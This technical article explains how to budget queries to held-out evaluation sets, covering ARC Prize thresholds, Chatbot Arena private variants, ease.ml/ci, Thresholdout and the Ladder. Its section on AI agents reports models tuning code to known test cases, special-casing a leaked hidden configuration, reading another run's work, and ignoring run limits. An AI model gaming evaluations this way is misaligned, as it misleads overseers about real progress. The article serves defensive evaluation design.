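ARC Prize verifies an outside submission only if its public and semi-private scores differ by no more than a set limit, which depends on the benchmark version. The limit is 10 points for ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones, and 3 points for ARC-AGI-2, where the two sets are about equally hard. It is 15 points for ARC-AGI-3, because the public tasks are harder. With a single limit for all three versions, differences in difficulty between the sets would be mistaken for overfitting.

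Even the adjusted thresholds can mislead on small sets. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, lists 120 semi-private tasks for ARC-AGI-2. If the tasks were independent draws, a system with a true score of 50% would have a standard error of 4.6 points. Chance alone would move its score by more than the permitted 3 points about half the time.

ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists early ARC-AGI-1 results, including a program that scored 39% on the public tasks and 17% on the semi-private ones. Another system scored 42% and 43%. Three general language models, included as baselines, scored 3.5 to 7 points lower on the semi-private tasks. Harder semi-private tasks could explain gaps of that size but not the 22-point gap, which suggests that the first program's design suited the public tasks in particular.

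ARC Prize also treats a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores as a warning that the semi-private tasks may have leaked. Anyone can train on the public tasks, so scores on them should be higher. For an internal team, a shrinking gap between development and validation scores can likewise mean that validation items have leaked to the developers.

### How developers got around the limits

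In May 2015, ImageNet announced that a group had evaded its limit of two test submissions a week. A follow-up notice identified the group as a team from the Chinese company Baidu. The team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in five and a half months, when the limit allowed about 48. It made more than 40 of the submissions within five days in March.

The organizers said the team could pick the best of many very similar models by its test score, for a "small but potentially significant" gain. They said it could also choose its next research direction from the test results, which is adaptive use of the test set. The organizers said the team's results were not directly comparable with those of other teams. They also asked it not to submit anything for 12 months, because later models could build on what the team had learned. The team apologized for what it called a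 mistake.

#### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Selective reporting can have a similar effect without breaking any limit. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by the votes of visitors who compare two anonymous responses. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. A company could check its private scores and put only the best variant on the public ranking.

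To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

Arena replied that any company could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024, and that the difference between the identical copies' scores was ordinary noise because their intervals overlapped. This is true, but a company that publishes only its highest score benefits from that noise. With intervals of about 21 points each way, the higher-scoring of two identical copies would on average score 6 points above its true rating, and the highest-scoring of 27 would score about 22 points above it. More votes reduce this effect, which Arena estimated at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes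 arrive.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors had submitted models from the company Cohere, and Arena was defending its own ranking. Arena accepted that companies could test privately, so the two sides disagreed mainly about how large the effect was and who knew about this option.

Singh and colleagues proposed publishing every score and allowing perhaps three private variants at a time. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows several private variants, but it marks a previously tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the model's release. This is a sound remedy for selection bias because the new votes remove the luck that came from picking the highest score. It isn't available for a stored set of labels, which receives no new votes.

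However, new votes don't erase what a company has already learned about the visitors' questions. By submitting three variants instead of one, the researchers raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated benchmark with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a judge model instead of human votes, so the gain may not carry over to Arena's own ranking.

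These cases favor keeping a single query count for the whole of a team's own validation set. If ten engineers each make five queries and share their results, the team has seen 50 results from the set. The VQA organizers counted submissions by team and forbade multiple accounts for one project. Logging every query, including those for failed and abandoned candidates, also prevents a team from reporting the best of five checks as if it were the only one.

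### Enforcing access when the developer is an AI agent

The ImageNet and VQA rules worked partly because people could understand them and had reputations to lose. An AI agent that runs experiments by itself may have only an instruction to raise a score. It also works much faster, and if each round takes five minutes, it can make 200 queries in under 17 hours.

An agent can exploit an evaluation without being told to. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models write and revise programs for graphics processors. The search kept a new program if it scored better on a few known test configurations, and Gallego then tested the final version on a hidden configuration. Of 53 programs that improved on the known configurations, 16 failed to improve on the hidden one. Two of these failed only because the hardware was already near its limit. Most of the other 14 contained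 code that was tuned to the known configurations and ran slowly or gave wrong results elsewhere.

Three of the task descriptions accidentally mentioned the hidden configuration. Some of the models wrote special code for that case and passed the check. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the searches, the special code disappeared. A reward model has fewer ways to recognize a test item than these programs, which were measured on speed, but the same caution applies to documents about a preference set. An agent that reads which datasets supplied the sealed prompts can tune its training data to those datasets.

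Written rules also miss leaks that nobody anticipated. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one agent read another's unfinished solution through a version-control database that both runs shared. It recommends giving each run a fresh copy of the code, keeping test data off the disk, and checking the agent's persistent memory and account settings, which can carry information from one run to the next. Error reports may show the agent its inputs and predictions, but never the correct labels.

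Evaluation developers can enforce most of this in software. Hambardzumyan and colleagues scored each candidate in a separate container (an isolated computing environment) and returned only the score. *FML-bench* told one agent not to change the evaluation files, and restored them before every round in case it did. A later version selects the candidate with the best validation result once the agent has used up its steps, then tests it once on data the agent never had access to.

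For a reward model, a similar server would store the hidden comparisons, count the queries and reject any request beyond the budget. The agent would submit a model and receive a short answer. The server would also have to block the model's network access and withhold its printed output, because the model reads the items and could otherwise leak them. ARC Prize checks submitted code for the same risk.

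Hiding a file offers little protection if the labels are also available online. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) warns that an agent with internet access could download or reconstruct the held-out data, and recommends turning off internet access or restricting the files an agent can open. The study assembled its final test data only after the search had ended, so the agent's workspace did not contain the data during the search. A team can do the same with human preferences by having annotators label the sealed comparisons after the agent has submitted its last candidate.

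## Setting the number of queries a set may answer

A query budget is the number of queries a set may answer before the team replaces it. It depends on the number of labels, n, and two values the team chooses. The error tolerance, ε, is the largest acceptable error in a score, and the failure probability, δ, is the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε. With 2,000 labeled comparisons, a tolerance of 5 points and a failure probability of 5%, a set can answer about 1,100 queries if the developers never see the answers, but only about 10 if they learn whether each version passed.

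### One query

The calculation starts from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent items, each scored between 0 and 1, the chance that a system's score on the set exceeds its population score by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For a tolerance of 5 points and a failure probability of 5%, the inequality gives 3.0/0.005, or about 600 labels. It is more cautious than the standard-error formula because it holds for any sample size and any true score, whereas the formula relies on a normal approximation. For a single query on 2,000 labels, the inequality allows for an error of 2.7 points, compared with 1.7 points from the normal approximation at a true score of 70%.

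This form of the inequality covers only overestimates, which cause false promotions. A false promotion means accepting a new version that is no better than the current one on the population score. A team that also needs to guard against underestimates should replace ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ), which lowers the two budgets in the example to about 550 and 9.

The pass mark should be the target score plus the tolerance. If the tolerance is 5 points and the team wants to be confident that a reward model's population score is above 70%, it should pass the model only if it scores above 75% on the set. A model with a population score of 75% will then fail about half the time, so a wide tolerance leads the team to reject real improvements.

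The items also have to be independent. If the 2,000 comparisons come from only 500 prompts, the cautious choice is to average the results for each prompt and set n to 500. At a tolerance of 5 points, 500 prompts are too few for even one query.

### Queries whose answers stay hidden

Every additional query is another chance of a large error. According to the union bound, the chance of at least one such error in H queries is no more than the sum of the separate chances. Allowing each query a failure probability of δ/H therefore keeps the total within δ:

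n = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

H = δe^(2nε²)

In the example, 2nε² is 10, and 0.05 × e^10 is 1,101. Because the number of hidden queries, H, appears inside a logarithm, doubling it takes only 139 more labels.

The team can test these versions over many months, but no version may depend on an earlier answer. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes software that tests each new version of a model automatically and enforces this rule. In its hidden mode, the software accepts every version the developers submit and emails the result to an address they can't read. If the person who reads those emails tells the developers which approach to pursue, the answers are no longer hidden.

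### Pass/fail answers that developers see

Once developers see the answers, version 2 can depend on how version 1 did, so the formula for hidden queries no longer applies. But the number of versions they might submit is still limited. Version 1 is fixed before the first query. The developers will build one version 2 if version 1 passes and a different one if it fails, and each version 2 can likewise lead to two possible version 3s. Over three queries, there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible versions, of which the developers submit three. Over H queries, there are 2^H − 1 possible versions.

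Renggli and colleagues apply the union bound to all of them, including those that nobody ever builds. A particular sequence of passes and failures determines each possible version without any further reference to the evaluation set, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. Rounding the count up to 2^H gives

n = (H ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

H = (2nε² − ln(1/δ)) / ln 2

For the example, H is (10 − 3.0)/0.693, or 10.1, so the set can answer 10 queries.

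The argument assumes that the earlier answers fully determine the next version. Developers also read new papers, collect more training data and use random seeds. These don't affect the result as long as they are independent of the evaluation set, because the same count applies whatever the papers, data and seeds are.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove a more general form of this result. The chance of a bad outcome grows at most in proportion to the number of possible answers, and over successive queries those numbers multiply. A team can therefore check any arrangement by counting N, the number of different versions that the set might have to score:

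N ≤ δe^(2nε²)

The 2,000 labels in the example can cover 1,101 versions, and each hidden query uses up one. Ten visible answers could lead to 1,023 different versions, which is within that limit, but an eleventh would raise the total to 2,047, which exceeds it.

The table shows how the budget changes with the tolerance and the number of labels, at a failure probability of 5%.

| Labels | Tolerance | Hidden answers | Visible pass/fail answers |
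|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3 points | 1 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 4 points | 30 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 5 points | 1,101 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 3 points | 405 | 8 |
| 5,000 | 4 points | About 444,000 | 18 |
| 5,000 | 5 points | Over 3 billion | 31 |

Each additional visible answer requires ln 2/(2ε²) more labels, which is 139 at a tolerance ε of 5 points and 3,466 at 1 point. Accepting a higher failure probability increases the budget very little. In the example, raising that probability from 5% to 20% increases the budget from 10 visible answers to 12.

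### The label requirements of ease.ml/ci

Renggli and colleagues calculated sample sizes for 32 queries, or about one new version per working day for a month or so. The table gives their figures for 99.99% reliability (a 0.01% chance of failure).

| What the test measures | Tolerance | Labels, answers hidden | Labels, answers visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version's score | 5 points | 2,536 | 6,279 |
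| One version's score | 1 point | 63,381 | 156,956 |
| Gain over the old version | 5 points | 10,696 | 25,668 |
| Gain over the old version | 1 point | 267,385 | 641,684 |

At a tolerance of 5 points, letting developers see the answers raises the number of labels needed from 2,536 to 6,279. That is far below the 81,152 needed to give each of the 32 versions its own fresh set. At a tolerance of 1 point, all three figures are 25 times as large. Renggli and colleagues considered 30,000 to 60,000 labels practical for 32 evaluations, but they assumed 2 seconds per label, and people need much longer to compare two long responses.

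Measuring a gain over the old version takes about four times as many labels as measuring one score, because both scores must be accurate to within half the tolerance. In the example of 2,000 comparisons, the 10 queries test a version's own score against a fixed pass mark, but measuring the difference between two versions to within 5 points would take 2,951 labels for even one query. The system's label-saving methods can reduce the number of labels needed about tenfold when successive versions give the same answer on most items.

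### Replacing the set after a pass

In the third mode of ease.ml/ci, developers learn whether each version passed, yet each set needs no more labels than in the hidden mode, because the set is replaced as soon as a version passes. Every earlier answer from a set still in use must therefore have been a failure. Only one sequence of answers can lead to each new version, so H queries involve H possible versions instead of 2^H − 1.

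But the set may not last for all H queries. Renggli and colleagues recommend this mode for tests that versions rarely pass, such as one that requires a 10-point gain. Suppose a team tests 32 versions at a tolerance of 5 points and 99.99% reliability. If one version passes partway through, the team needs two sets of 2,536 labels, 5,072 in total. If two pass, it needs three sets, or 7,608 labels, which is more than the 6,279 it would need to keep one set and show all the answers.

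The failure probability also applies to each set separately. With six sets in a year and a failure probability of 5% for each, the chance of at least one large error could reach 30% by the union bound. Dividing the 5% among the six sets keeps that chance to at most 5% and still allows 183 queries for each set of 2,000 labels.

A team can also choose a limit between one pass and no limit. If it replaces the set after the second pass, then before query t the developers have seen either only failures or a single pass at one of the t − 1 earlier queries, so there are t possible histories. Over H queries, that adds up to H(H + 1)/2 possible versions, so the 1,101 versions in the example allow 46 queries. The same method gives the other rows of this table, again for 2,000 labels, a tolerance of 5 points and a failure probability of 5%.

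| When the team replaces the set | Most queries it can answer |
|---|---|
| After the first pass | 1,101 |
| After the second pass | 46 |
| After the third pass | 18 |
| After the fourth pass | 13 |
| Only when the budget runs out | 10 |

Bertran and colleagues used this kind of count for their research agents, which learned only whether each model had improved on the best so far. They set limits of 50 queries and 7 improvements in advance. With 5,000 labels and 95% confidence, their basic formula gives a tolerance of 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 points for the seventh. Counting all 2^50 possible histories would give a tolerance of 6.2 points.

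### What counts as a query

Viewing a score counts as a query even if nobody records the result. An engineer who sees a score on a dashboard and decides to ignore it has still used a query, because no one can check whether the score affected the next decision.

The pass/fail formula understates how much of the budget more informative answers use. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated improvements to AI agents, extends the bound to any kind of feedback by using the logarithm of the number of possible answers. A pass/fail answer has two possible values and an exact score on 2,000 comparisons has 2,001, so the exact score uses as much of the budget as log₂ 2,001, or about 11, pass/fail answers. The table applies the same conversion to other common uses of a 2,000-item set.

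| Use of the set | Possible answers | Equivalent pass/fail answers |
|---|---|---|
| One pass/fail check | 2 | 1 |
| Early stopping, with up to 20 checks | 21 | 4.4 |
| Pass/fail results for 8 subgroups | 256 | 8 |
| One exact score on a dashboard | 2,001 | 11 |
| Ten checkpoints plotted with exact scores | 2,001^10 | 110 |
| A list of the items a model got wrong | 2^2,000 | 2,000 |

A single exact score exceeds the example's budget of 10. A training curve uses far more, even though the team may think of it as one plot. Early stopping uses less than its number of checks suggests, because training ends at the first "stop" and only the timing of that stop can vary. Early stopping still counts against the budget even if no one sees the results, because it determines which model the team keeps.

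Subgroup scores can have larger errors because they use fewer comparisons. If 200 of the 2,000 comparisons concern programming, Hoeffding's inequality allows for an error of up to 8.7 points in a single programming score, so the query budget for the whole set at a tolerance of 5 points does not apply to that subgroup.

Testing several finalists together also uses more of the budget than testing one. Suppose a team submits three reward models in each round and learns only which one did best. The set might have to score 3 versions in the first round, 9 in the second and 27 in the third. Over six rounds the total is 1,092, just within the example's limit of 1,101. If the team learns only whether at least one of the three passed, it can run eight rounds. If it uses the development set to choose one finalist and submits only that one, it can run ten.

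Repeating an identical evaluation uses none of the query budget if the result is certain to be the same. A judge model that samples its verdicts can give a different answer each time, so each repeated run counts as a new query.

### Keeping a query log

A written log prevents disagreement about how much of the budget is left. For each query, it should record the version, who or what asked, the question, the answer and how much of the budget the query used. The evaluation server should write the entry before it returns the answer, so that disappointing results stay on record. This example uses the 2,000-comparison set, with a budget of 10 pass/fail answers and a pass mark of 75%.

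| Date | Version | Asked by | Question | Answer | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | 12 | Training team | Above 75%? | Fail | 1 of 10 |
| March 10 | 13 | Tuning program | Above 75%? | Pass | 2 of 10 |
| March 12 | 13 | Engineer, on dashboard | Exact score | 77.3% | 13 of 10 |

The engineer uses up the budget by looking at the dashboard on March 12. The first two answers remain valid, but if version 14's developers know the exact score, the guarantee no longer covers that version at a tolerance of 5 points.

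ease.ml/ci counts queries and triggers a new-set alarm when the budget runs out. The system then requests new labels, and developers can use the old set for their daily work. In the third mode, the first pass also triggers the alarm.

Enforcing a query budget on the server is more reliable than telling an AI agent what its budget is. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, the agent read a log of its earlier results at each restart and was told how many experiments remained. The number it ran still varied because nothing forced it to stop.

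### Deciding when to stop

Before the first query, the team should write down the query budget, the tolerance, the failure probability and any limit on passes. It should stop querying the set when it reaches the budget or the limit on passes, or when someone discovers that developers have seen the set's items or unlogged results. Stopping early is safe because the guarantee covers every answer up to the limit.

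Extending the budget is not safe, however promising the next version looks. If the team had planned for 20 visible answers from the start, the tolerance would have been 6.5 points instead of 5. Switching to 6.5 points after the tenth answer doesn't fully restore the guarantee, because a team that has extended its budget once may do so again. The guarantee on accepted changes in *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also requires the number of queries to be fixed in advance.

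A team that can't predict how many queries it will need can divide the failure probability over an unlimited series. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives round t a share of 1/(t(t + 1)), so the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 1. With these shares and 2,000 labels, the pass/fail bound gives a tolerance of 3.0 points for the first query, 5.9 for the tenth and 7.5 for the twentieth. The team can keep going as long as the current tolerance is still useful, though the tolerance at the tenth query is slightly wider than a fixed budget would give.

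### Whether the bounds are too strict

One objection to these formulas is that they guard against a developer who is deliberately trying to overfit the hidden set, which few teams face. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of ease.ml/ci in a later review, *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021). A more realistic model of developers might reduce the number of labels needed. The union bound also adds up the chances of error as if each possible version failed on different data, but successive versions of a reward model tend to make the same mistakes.

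Against a hostile developer, though, the bound is not very loose. A developer could submit nine random lists of answers to the 2,000 comparisons and learn only whether each scored above 50%. Flipping every answer in the low-scoring lists and then taking a majority vote across all nine would produce a tenth list that scores about 52.2% on average, although its population score is 50%. Ordinary sampling error adds to that 2.2-point gain, so a tolerance of 5 points is cautious but not excessive. Sun and colleagues also prove that, for one class of promotion rules, the evidence required for a promotion must keep rising to stop an adaptive search from eventually causing a false one. Some of the strictness is therefore unavoidable if the guarantee must hold against every possible developer.

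Experimental results suggest that a strict budget need not slow development. Sun and colleagues had a language model propose up to eight changes to a forest-cover classifier in each of 200 rounds, using evaluation sets of 2,000 or 10,000 items. With the least reliable competing method, 20.7% of promotions were false when checked on 50,000 separate items. Their own method, which counts possible histories and reveals only the promotion decision, made no false promotions, and its final performance was within 0.04 points of the best competitors. Human preference labels are noisier than forest-cover labels, so the same method would probably miss more real improvements in a preference task.

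In the experiments by Bertran and colleagues, the gaps between validation and holdout scores stayed well within the guarantee. On five classification tasks, a tighter version of their bound allowed for errors of about 0.6 to 2.5 points, while the gaps ranged from 0 to 1.9 points. Those validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 items, but a set of 2,000 comparisons would give wider bounds.

Very small sets can be useful even without a meaningful guarantee. Li and colleagues let coding agents write reusable instructions for themselves and kept each new batch only if it raised the score on 50 validation tasks by at least 2 points. They used the same 50 tasks for up to 100 decisions. Hoeffding's inequality allows for an error of 17 points in a single score on 50 tasks, so it couldn't justify any of those decisions. Yet on 100 separate tasks, the agents that used the validation step finished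 14.9 points above their starting score on average, compared with 0.9 points for agents that skipped it.

#### When a looser budget is defensible

A team can reasonably exceed the formula's budget for a validation set if whatever it promotes is also checked against a sealed test set, because a false promotion then wastes some development time but does not reach users unchecked. The case for a looser budget is stronger when the team is choosing among a few distinct approaches and acts only on gains well above the sampling error. These conditions held in most of the settings where researchers have measured only mild overfitting.

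The team should still set a limit and state how much it weakens the guarantee. For example, allowing 30 visible answers from the 2,000-comparison set widens the guaranteed tolerance from 5 points to 7.7. When the set reaches its limit, the team can score the latest version on fresh labels from the same source. If the old and new scores are close, the team has some reason to allow as many queries next time. But with 2,000 labels in each set and a true score of 70%, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so this check can easily miss an optimism gap of 2 points.

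The strict formula is right for a sealed test set, because no later test will catch that set's errors. It also suits a validation set that an automated search queries continuously, since the studies of ordinary development provide little evidence that such use is safe.

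## Limiting what each answer reveals

At a tolerance of 5 points, a set of 2,000 labeled comparisons can support ten pass/fail queries but only one exact score. A team can therefore run more queries on the same labels by telling developers less each time.

### Feedback from most to least revealing

At a failure probability of 5%, the 2,000 comparisons in this example can cover 1,101 possible versions. The table applies that limit to several forms of feedback. Version 1 doesn't depend on any earlier answer, so the set can always be used for one query, however detailed the reply.

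| What developers see | Possible answers | Queries the set can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which items the model got wrong | 2^2,000 | 1 |
| Exact scores for 8 subgroups of 250 items | 251^8 | 1 |
| Exact overall score | 2,001 | 1 |
| Score to the nearest whole point | 101 | 2 |
| Score within a 5-point band | 20 | 3 |
| Pass, near miss or clear failure | 3 | 7 |
| Pass or fail | 2 | 10 |

The first three rows allow the same number of queries but reveal very different amounts about the labels. Each comparison has only two possible answers, so a list of the model's mistakes reveals all 2,000 labels at once. Eight exact subgroup scores reveal as much information as 64 pass/fail answers, compared with 11 for one exact overall score.

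Rounding scores offers limited protection, because a determined developer can still extract individual labels. Suppose a model scores 70.4% on 1,000 comparisons and the server reports 70%. If the developer changes one answer, the reported score rises to 71% if the new answer is correct and stays at 70% if it is wrong. Finding a model this close to a rounding boundary takes some extra queries, but each later query reveals a label. Reporting pass or fail against a fixed mark has the same weakness.

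### Thresholdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* introduced Thresholdout, an algorithm that needs two sets, an open one that developers can study freely and a hidden holdout set. It returns a number for every query, but bases that number on the hidden labels only when the score on the open set is misleading.

1. The team chooses a threshold, such as 4 points, an amount of random noise, and a budget of disagreements.
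2. For each new version, the server computes the score on the open set and the score on the hidden set.
3. It adds noise to the threshold and checks whether the gap between the two scores exceeds the result.
4. If the gap is smaller, the server returns the open-set score. Developers learn only that the two scores roughly agree.
5. If the gap is larger, the server returns the hidden-set score plus noise and subtracts one from the budget.
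6. When the budget reaches zero, the server stops answering.

For example, if a judge model scores 74% on the open set and 72% on the hidden set, the server would usually return 74% and deduct nothing from the budget. If a later version scores 81% and 73%, the server might return 73.6% and deduct one disagreement.

The open set is a training set in the paper, but the theorem allows any other data in that role. A team that trains reward models should use its development set. A reward model often scores much higher on the comparisons it trained on than on new ones, so using its training set would produce a disagreement on nearly every query.

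The noise stops developers from probing the threshold as they could probe a rounding boundary. Adding noise is a technique from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a dataset while revealing very little about any one record. An algorithm has privacy parameter ε if replacing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.05, the probability changes by at most about 5%.

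Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, connect this property to overfitting. If developers can reach the hidden set only through an algorithm with privacy parameter ε, the chance that a chosen version's score on that set is off by more than ε is at most

6e^(−ε²n)

With 2,000 labels and ε = 0.05, this is 4% for each version. The bound holds however developers use the answers, because further processing cannot make a private answer less private.

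#### The price of the noise

Noise reduces overfitting but makes each answer less accurate. Dwork and colleagues describe the two extremes: exact scores, which match the hidden set perfectly but offer no protection against adaptive use, and a fixed reply to every query, which is impossible to overfit but useless. The total error is the noise plus the remaining overfitting error.

For a small set, the noise has to be large. Suppose the server reports m scores on n items, with a privacy parameter of ε for the whole series. Replacing one item moves a score by at most 1/n. If the server uses Laplace noise, a standard choice in differential privacy, and divides the privacy allowance equally, the average size of the noise is

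m/(nε)

For ten scores, 2,000 labels and ε = 0.05, the noise is 10 points, compared with a tolerance of 5 points for ten plain pass/fail answers from the same set. The noise falls to 1 point with 20,000 labels and to 0.1 points with 200,000.

Noise is more useful when a large set must answer many queries. If the server reports exact averages, the number of labels needed can grow in proportion to the number of queries. Dwork and colleagues prove that independent noise on each answer reduces this to roughly the square root of the number of queries. Thresholdout does better still when disagreements are rare. For m queries and B disagreements, it needs

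n ≥ C × (ln(m/δ)/ε²) × min(B, √(B ln(ln(m/δ)/ε)))

where ε is now the error tolerance, δ is the failure probability and C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The first factor after C is roughly what m versions would need if the team had fixed them all in advance. The second is the surcharge for disagreements. The number of queries can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the set, provided the number of disagreements grows more slowly than its square.

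The constants matter more than the growth rates in practice. For 100 queries, a tolerance of 5 points and a failure probability of 5%, the proof uses noise with a scale of 0.006 points. By the earlier arithmetic, a single score released with that little noise has a privacy parameter of 0.05 only if the set has about 345,000 labels. Dwork and colleagues note that they don't intend the proof's settings for direct use, and that later proofs need fewer labels. Even so, a team with a few thousand labels will usually do better with pass/fail answers than with noisy scores.

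#### The random-label experiment

A simulation in the paper shows how the algorithm behaves when an analyst builds a classifier from data with nothing to learn. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 items, and each item had 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label. The analyst selected up to 500 attributes that correlated most strongly with the label in the training set. She kept those whose correlation had the same sign in the holdout set and was large enough in both, then combined them into a simple classifier. A team does something similar when it looks for features of a response, such as length or formatting, that seem to predict human preferences and then confirms them on the validation set.

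No classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on fresh data. With an ordinary holdout set, the classifier built from 500 attributes scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout set. Comparing the two scores did not reveal the overfitting, because the analyst had used both sets to choose the attributes.

When the procedure was repeated with Thresholdout and a threshold of 4 points, the classifier no longer overfitted the holdout set, and its reported accuracy was correct to within about 4 points. The design allows this error because the analyst sees the training score whenever the gap between the training and holdout scores is below the threshold.

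In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak real connection to the label, enough for a classifier using all 20 to be right about 61% of the time. Thresholdout did not hide this pattern, and the analyst still found a good classifier. But the theorem does not cover either experiment, because Dwork and colleagues used settings outside the range of their proof and a different type of noise from the one it assumes. The holdout set was also several times larger than many human preference sets.

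#### When most candidates overfit

Thresholdout works best when overfitting to the open set is rare. Nakkiran and Błasiok point out in *The Generic Holdout* that its budget runs out quickly if many proposals overfit the open data. A judge model's prompt normally does overfit after an engineer has spent weeks editing it to fix mistakes on the development set, so almost every version would trigger a disagreement between the open and holdout scores.

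One suggestion is to count only passes against the query budget, much as ease.ml/ci does when it replaces a set after a pass. The server reports only whether a proposal passed on the hidden set, and the team stops using the set after a small number of passes. If the team allows s proposals and k passes, the number of labels needed grows roughly as k log s.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder also reveals the most when a version succeeds. They designed it for contest rankings, which need an accurate best score so far but not an accurate score for every version. The server compares each new version's score with the last score it released. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the server releases it, rounded. Otherwise, the server repeats the previous score.

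The table shows a made-up series of reward models with a step of one point. The last column shows the replies of the one-bit ladder, a variant described below.

| Version | Score on the hidden set | Ladder | One-bit ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 70% | Improved |
| 2 | 70.9% | 70% | Improved |
| 3 | 69.8% | 70% | Not improved |
| 4 | 72.6% | 73% | Improved |
| 5 | 73.1% | 73% | Improved |
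| 6 | 74.2% | 74% | Improved |

The step hides version 2's gain of 0.6 points, which could easily be luck on a set of a few thousand items. It also hides that version 2 was better than version 1 and version 3 was worse. Small real gains can still show up later, because the server compares each new score with the last one it released. Three successive gains of half a point would together exceed the step, although the developers would not know at the time which changes to keep.

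This rule defeats the majority-vote procedure, which requires knowing whether each of hundreds of random lists scored above 50%. If a developer submitted 250 random lists in sequence, only about six would set a new record, and fewer would beat the previous record by a full point. The developer would have a handful of lists to combine instead of 250.

Allouah and Duchi explain in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) that, if the required accuracy stays constant, the Ladder needs a set of about the same order of size as would be needed for candidates fixed in advance. Greater accuracy requires more labels. Hardt later added noise to the Ladder, giving a worst-case error that shrinks roughly as n^(−2/5), where n is the number of labels. Quadrupling the labels then cuts that error by about 43%, whereas it would halve ordinary sampling error.

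### The one-bit ladder

Bertran and colleagues removed the score from the Ladder's reply altogether. Their version, which they used with automated research agents, works as follows.

1. Before the search, the team fixes the maximum number of queries, T, and the maximum number of improvements, K.
2. The agent submits a model, and the server scores it on the hidden set.
3. If the score beats the best so far, the server stores the model as the new best and replies "improved". Otherwise it replies "not improved".
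4. The search ends after T queries or K improvements, whichever comes first.

The first model always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to compare it with. Any later improved model depends on the hidden set only through the timing of the improvements before it. If the seventh improvement comes within 50 queries, the six improvements after the first can be placed among the other 49 queries in at most 14 million ways.

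In general, the number of possible histories for improvement j is N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1), the number of ways to choose j − 1 items from T − 1. For n labels and a failure probability δ divided equally among K improvements, the error is at most

ε_j = √(ln(2K × N_j/δ)/(2n))

This holds for all the improved models at once, with probability 1 − δ. The table gives the values for 5,000 labels, 50 queries, at most 7 improvements and 95% confidence.

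| Improvement | Possible histories | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 1.9 million | 4.5 points |
| 7 | 14 million | 4.7 points |

With 2,000 labels, the bounds would range from 3.8 to 7.4 points.

A team can use the bounds to check whether a search has made real progress. If the seventh model scores more than 7.1 points above the first on the 5,000 items, the two intervals do not overlap, so the seventh model's population score is also higher unless the guarantee has failed. A smaller gain may be real, but the guarantee does not establish it.

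Each additional improvement widens the bounds far more than each additional query does. Allowing 500 queries instead of 50, still with seven improvements, would widen the last bound from 4.7 to 6.0 points. Allowing 14 improvements in 50 queries would widen it almost as much, to 5.7 points. Reporting scores also widens the bounds. If the server reported a score to the nearest whole point at each improvement, as the Ladder does with a one-point step, the seventh bound would be 6.6 points. With exact scores at each improvement it would be 8.2 points, and with an exact score after every query the bound for the fiftieth version would exceed 20 points.

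Small, lucky gains are therefore a problem for the one-bit ladder. In the example of six reward models, version 2 would use one of the seven improvements for a gain of 0.6 points. The searches on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 each used all seven. A team can avoid wasting improvements by requiring a minimum gain, as the original Ladder does. The bound still holds because it depends only on the number of possible sequences of replies.

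For classification accuracy, Bertran and colleagues also derive a tighter bound that takes the score into account. On CIFAR-10, where the final model was right about 94% of the time, the tighter bound was at most 2.5 points instead of 4.7. The improvement would be much smaller for a preference model with 70% agreement, where the bound would shrink by only about 8%.

#### Did the agents need the scores?

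On each of eight tasks, Bertran's team ran the search three times with full scores and three times with one-bit replies. The one-bit searches matched or slightly exceeded the full-score searches on separate holdout data for every task, including the reward-model task. The team suggests that agents mostly choose among quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to detect without a precise score.

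Three runs per condition are too few to show that one-bit feedback is better, but they suggest that it did little harm to these agents' results. It could do more harm with a mature reward model, where the available gains are smaller. The agents could also examine the training data freely and could have set some aside for their own tests, so one-bit feedback would do more harm to a team with no other labels to study.

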